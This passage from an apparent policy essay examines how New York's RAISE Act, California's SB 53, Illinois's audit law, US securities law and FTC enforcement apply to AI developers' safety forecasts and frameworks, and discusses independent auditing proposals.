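Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same 30-day rule and ban on false statements as California's law. But it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, which could make vague frameworks riskier. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, and Davis Polk notes that the state can write further regulations. These might eventually require more specific plans.

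Under the statute's text, large developers can face penalties for any statement the ban covers. This contradicts Davis Polk's claim that the act provides no enforcement against false statements about catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers are under the same ban but don't face the penalties, and the same is true in California. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit dedicated to enforcing New York's law.

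### Statements to investors and consumers

Investors can sue a company under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to show that the company intended to deceive them. Securities regulations also require companies to describe their material cash needs and known trends and uncertainties reasonably likely to affect their finances, but they don't require an AI developer to forecast when its systems will automate research.

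In 1995, Congress gave forward-looking statements some protection from private lawsuits. A listed company is generally not liable for a forecast if it labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. This protection excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it does not cover the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Courts may still excuse a forecast in an initial public offering if the prospectus warned specifically about what went wrong. The 1995 protection can cover forecasts that Anthropic makes later as a listed company.

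Even without this protection, a wrong forecast is not automatically an untrue statement. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer.

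A developer that gives each of five independent events a 70 percent chance should expect all five to happen only about 17 percent of the time. If the law punished developers every time a forecast event failed to happen, it would usually punish this one, even if its probabilities were honest and accurate. Liability should depend on whether the developer believed what it said and had a reasonable basis for it.

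Inconsistency can be evidence on that question before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a company tells investors that it expects uninterrupted growth, while its internal safety plan gives a 40 percent chance that it will have to stop releasing models for six months. The growth may still happen, but investors would want to know about that estimate. If the safety team made the estimate a year earlier and has since withdrawn it, the case is much weaker, so a court would need to know who made each statement and when, as a claim table records.

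The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't need to prove intent. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is not a finding of deception, but the request suggests that the FTC is interested in present safeguards. A claim that monitoring is already in place is easier to disprove than a forecast of when it will be.

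### Testing California's own claims

Governments also publish assessments and dated plans, and California's SB 53 contains both. The legislature found that the AI frontier was "rapidly evolving" and that the law should keep pace with it, while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Yet the law defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of training compute, 10²⁶ operations.

This definition already fits the law's aim poorly because models that advance the frontier can fall below its compute threshold, as Kaplan's account of the 2026 Claude models shows. The law therefore requires no transparency report for those models, although Anthropic may publish one anyway. Better algorithms will let more such models fall below the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the governor signed the law in September 2025 will need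 about 2.5 × 10²⁵ by January 2027. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

The legislature anticipated the problem and required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. But legislators would have to amend the law to make any change. The state's claims are consistent if legislators act quickly on each recommendation. Even then, the compute needed for a given capability could fall by a factor of three to six between annual reviews.

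A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Code's drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass that level within a few years. The EU can change its threshold, but a body that planned to supervise 5 to 15 companies would be short of staff if it had to supervise many more.

SB 53 also calls for a group of experts to propose a public computing cluster, CalCompute, by the same date in January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it, so a claim table should list this condition beside the deadline.

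### Auditors with access to internal plans

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they comply with its law. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028. That is well after "early 2027", when Anthropic considers automated research plausible, and only three months before OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. Illinois isn't contradicting itself, since the forecasts are the companies' own, but anyone who takes those forecasts seriously should want audits sooner.

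An audit of whether a company follows its framework can also miss a conflict with the company's forecasts if the framework contains no forecasts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits, in which auditors would verify a company's safety claims using non-public information such as compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. The auditors could then check whether the company has assigned a safety milestone the engineers and chips it needs, which outsiders can almost never do.

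The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the next gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company says. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor could compare the company's published forecasts with the internal ones it receives, but could not be sure it had received all the internal ones.

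Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to include the conditions under which they are valid, and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors' independence is harder to arrange, since the company usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial relationships, limiting moves between auditors and developers, and creating a body to oversee the auditors. Such rules matter because a developer may hold a veto over a review, as Anthropic did over METR's.

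### The risk that developers will say less

If forecasts can lead to lawsuits, lawyers will advise companies to publish fewer of them, or to replace "we expect" with "could". The public would then know less about the companies' plans. Congress had a similar concern about financial forecasts when it protected them in 1995.

SB 53 creates a related incentive to promise less, because that is the easiest way to comply. The law penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework but lets the developer decide how demanding most of that framework is. Developers have weakened their commitments, but it would be hard to show that the law caused this. For example, in February 2025, seven months before California passed SB 53, Google DeepMind softened its promise to put development on hold.

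The objection is strongest against penalties for being wrong. The state laws mostly avoid such penalties through their good-faith exemptions, and some developers seem comfortable with the result. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. The endorsement may also mean that the laws require little that OpenAI wasn't already doing.

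Exempting honest mistakes doesn't give a company any reason to publish a forecast. The European Code deals with this by requiring an estimate, and companies have less to fear from being precise because they can send it confidentially. A signatory can still give a range as wide as 2027 to 2035. The AI Office could instead ask for probabilities at fixed dates, such as the end of each of the next four quarters, along with the expected completion date of each safeguard. The Office or an auditor could then publish how many safeguards were likely to be late, according to the developer's own estimates, without revealing those estimates.
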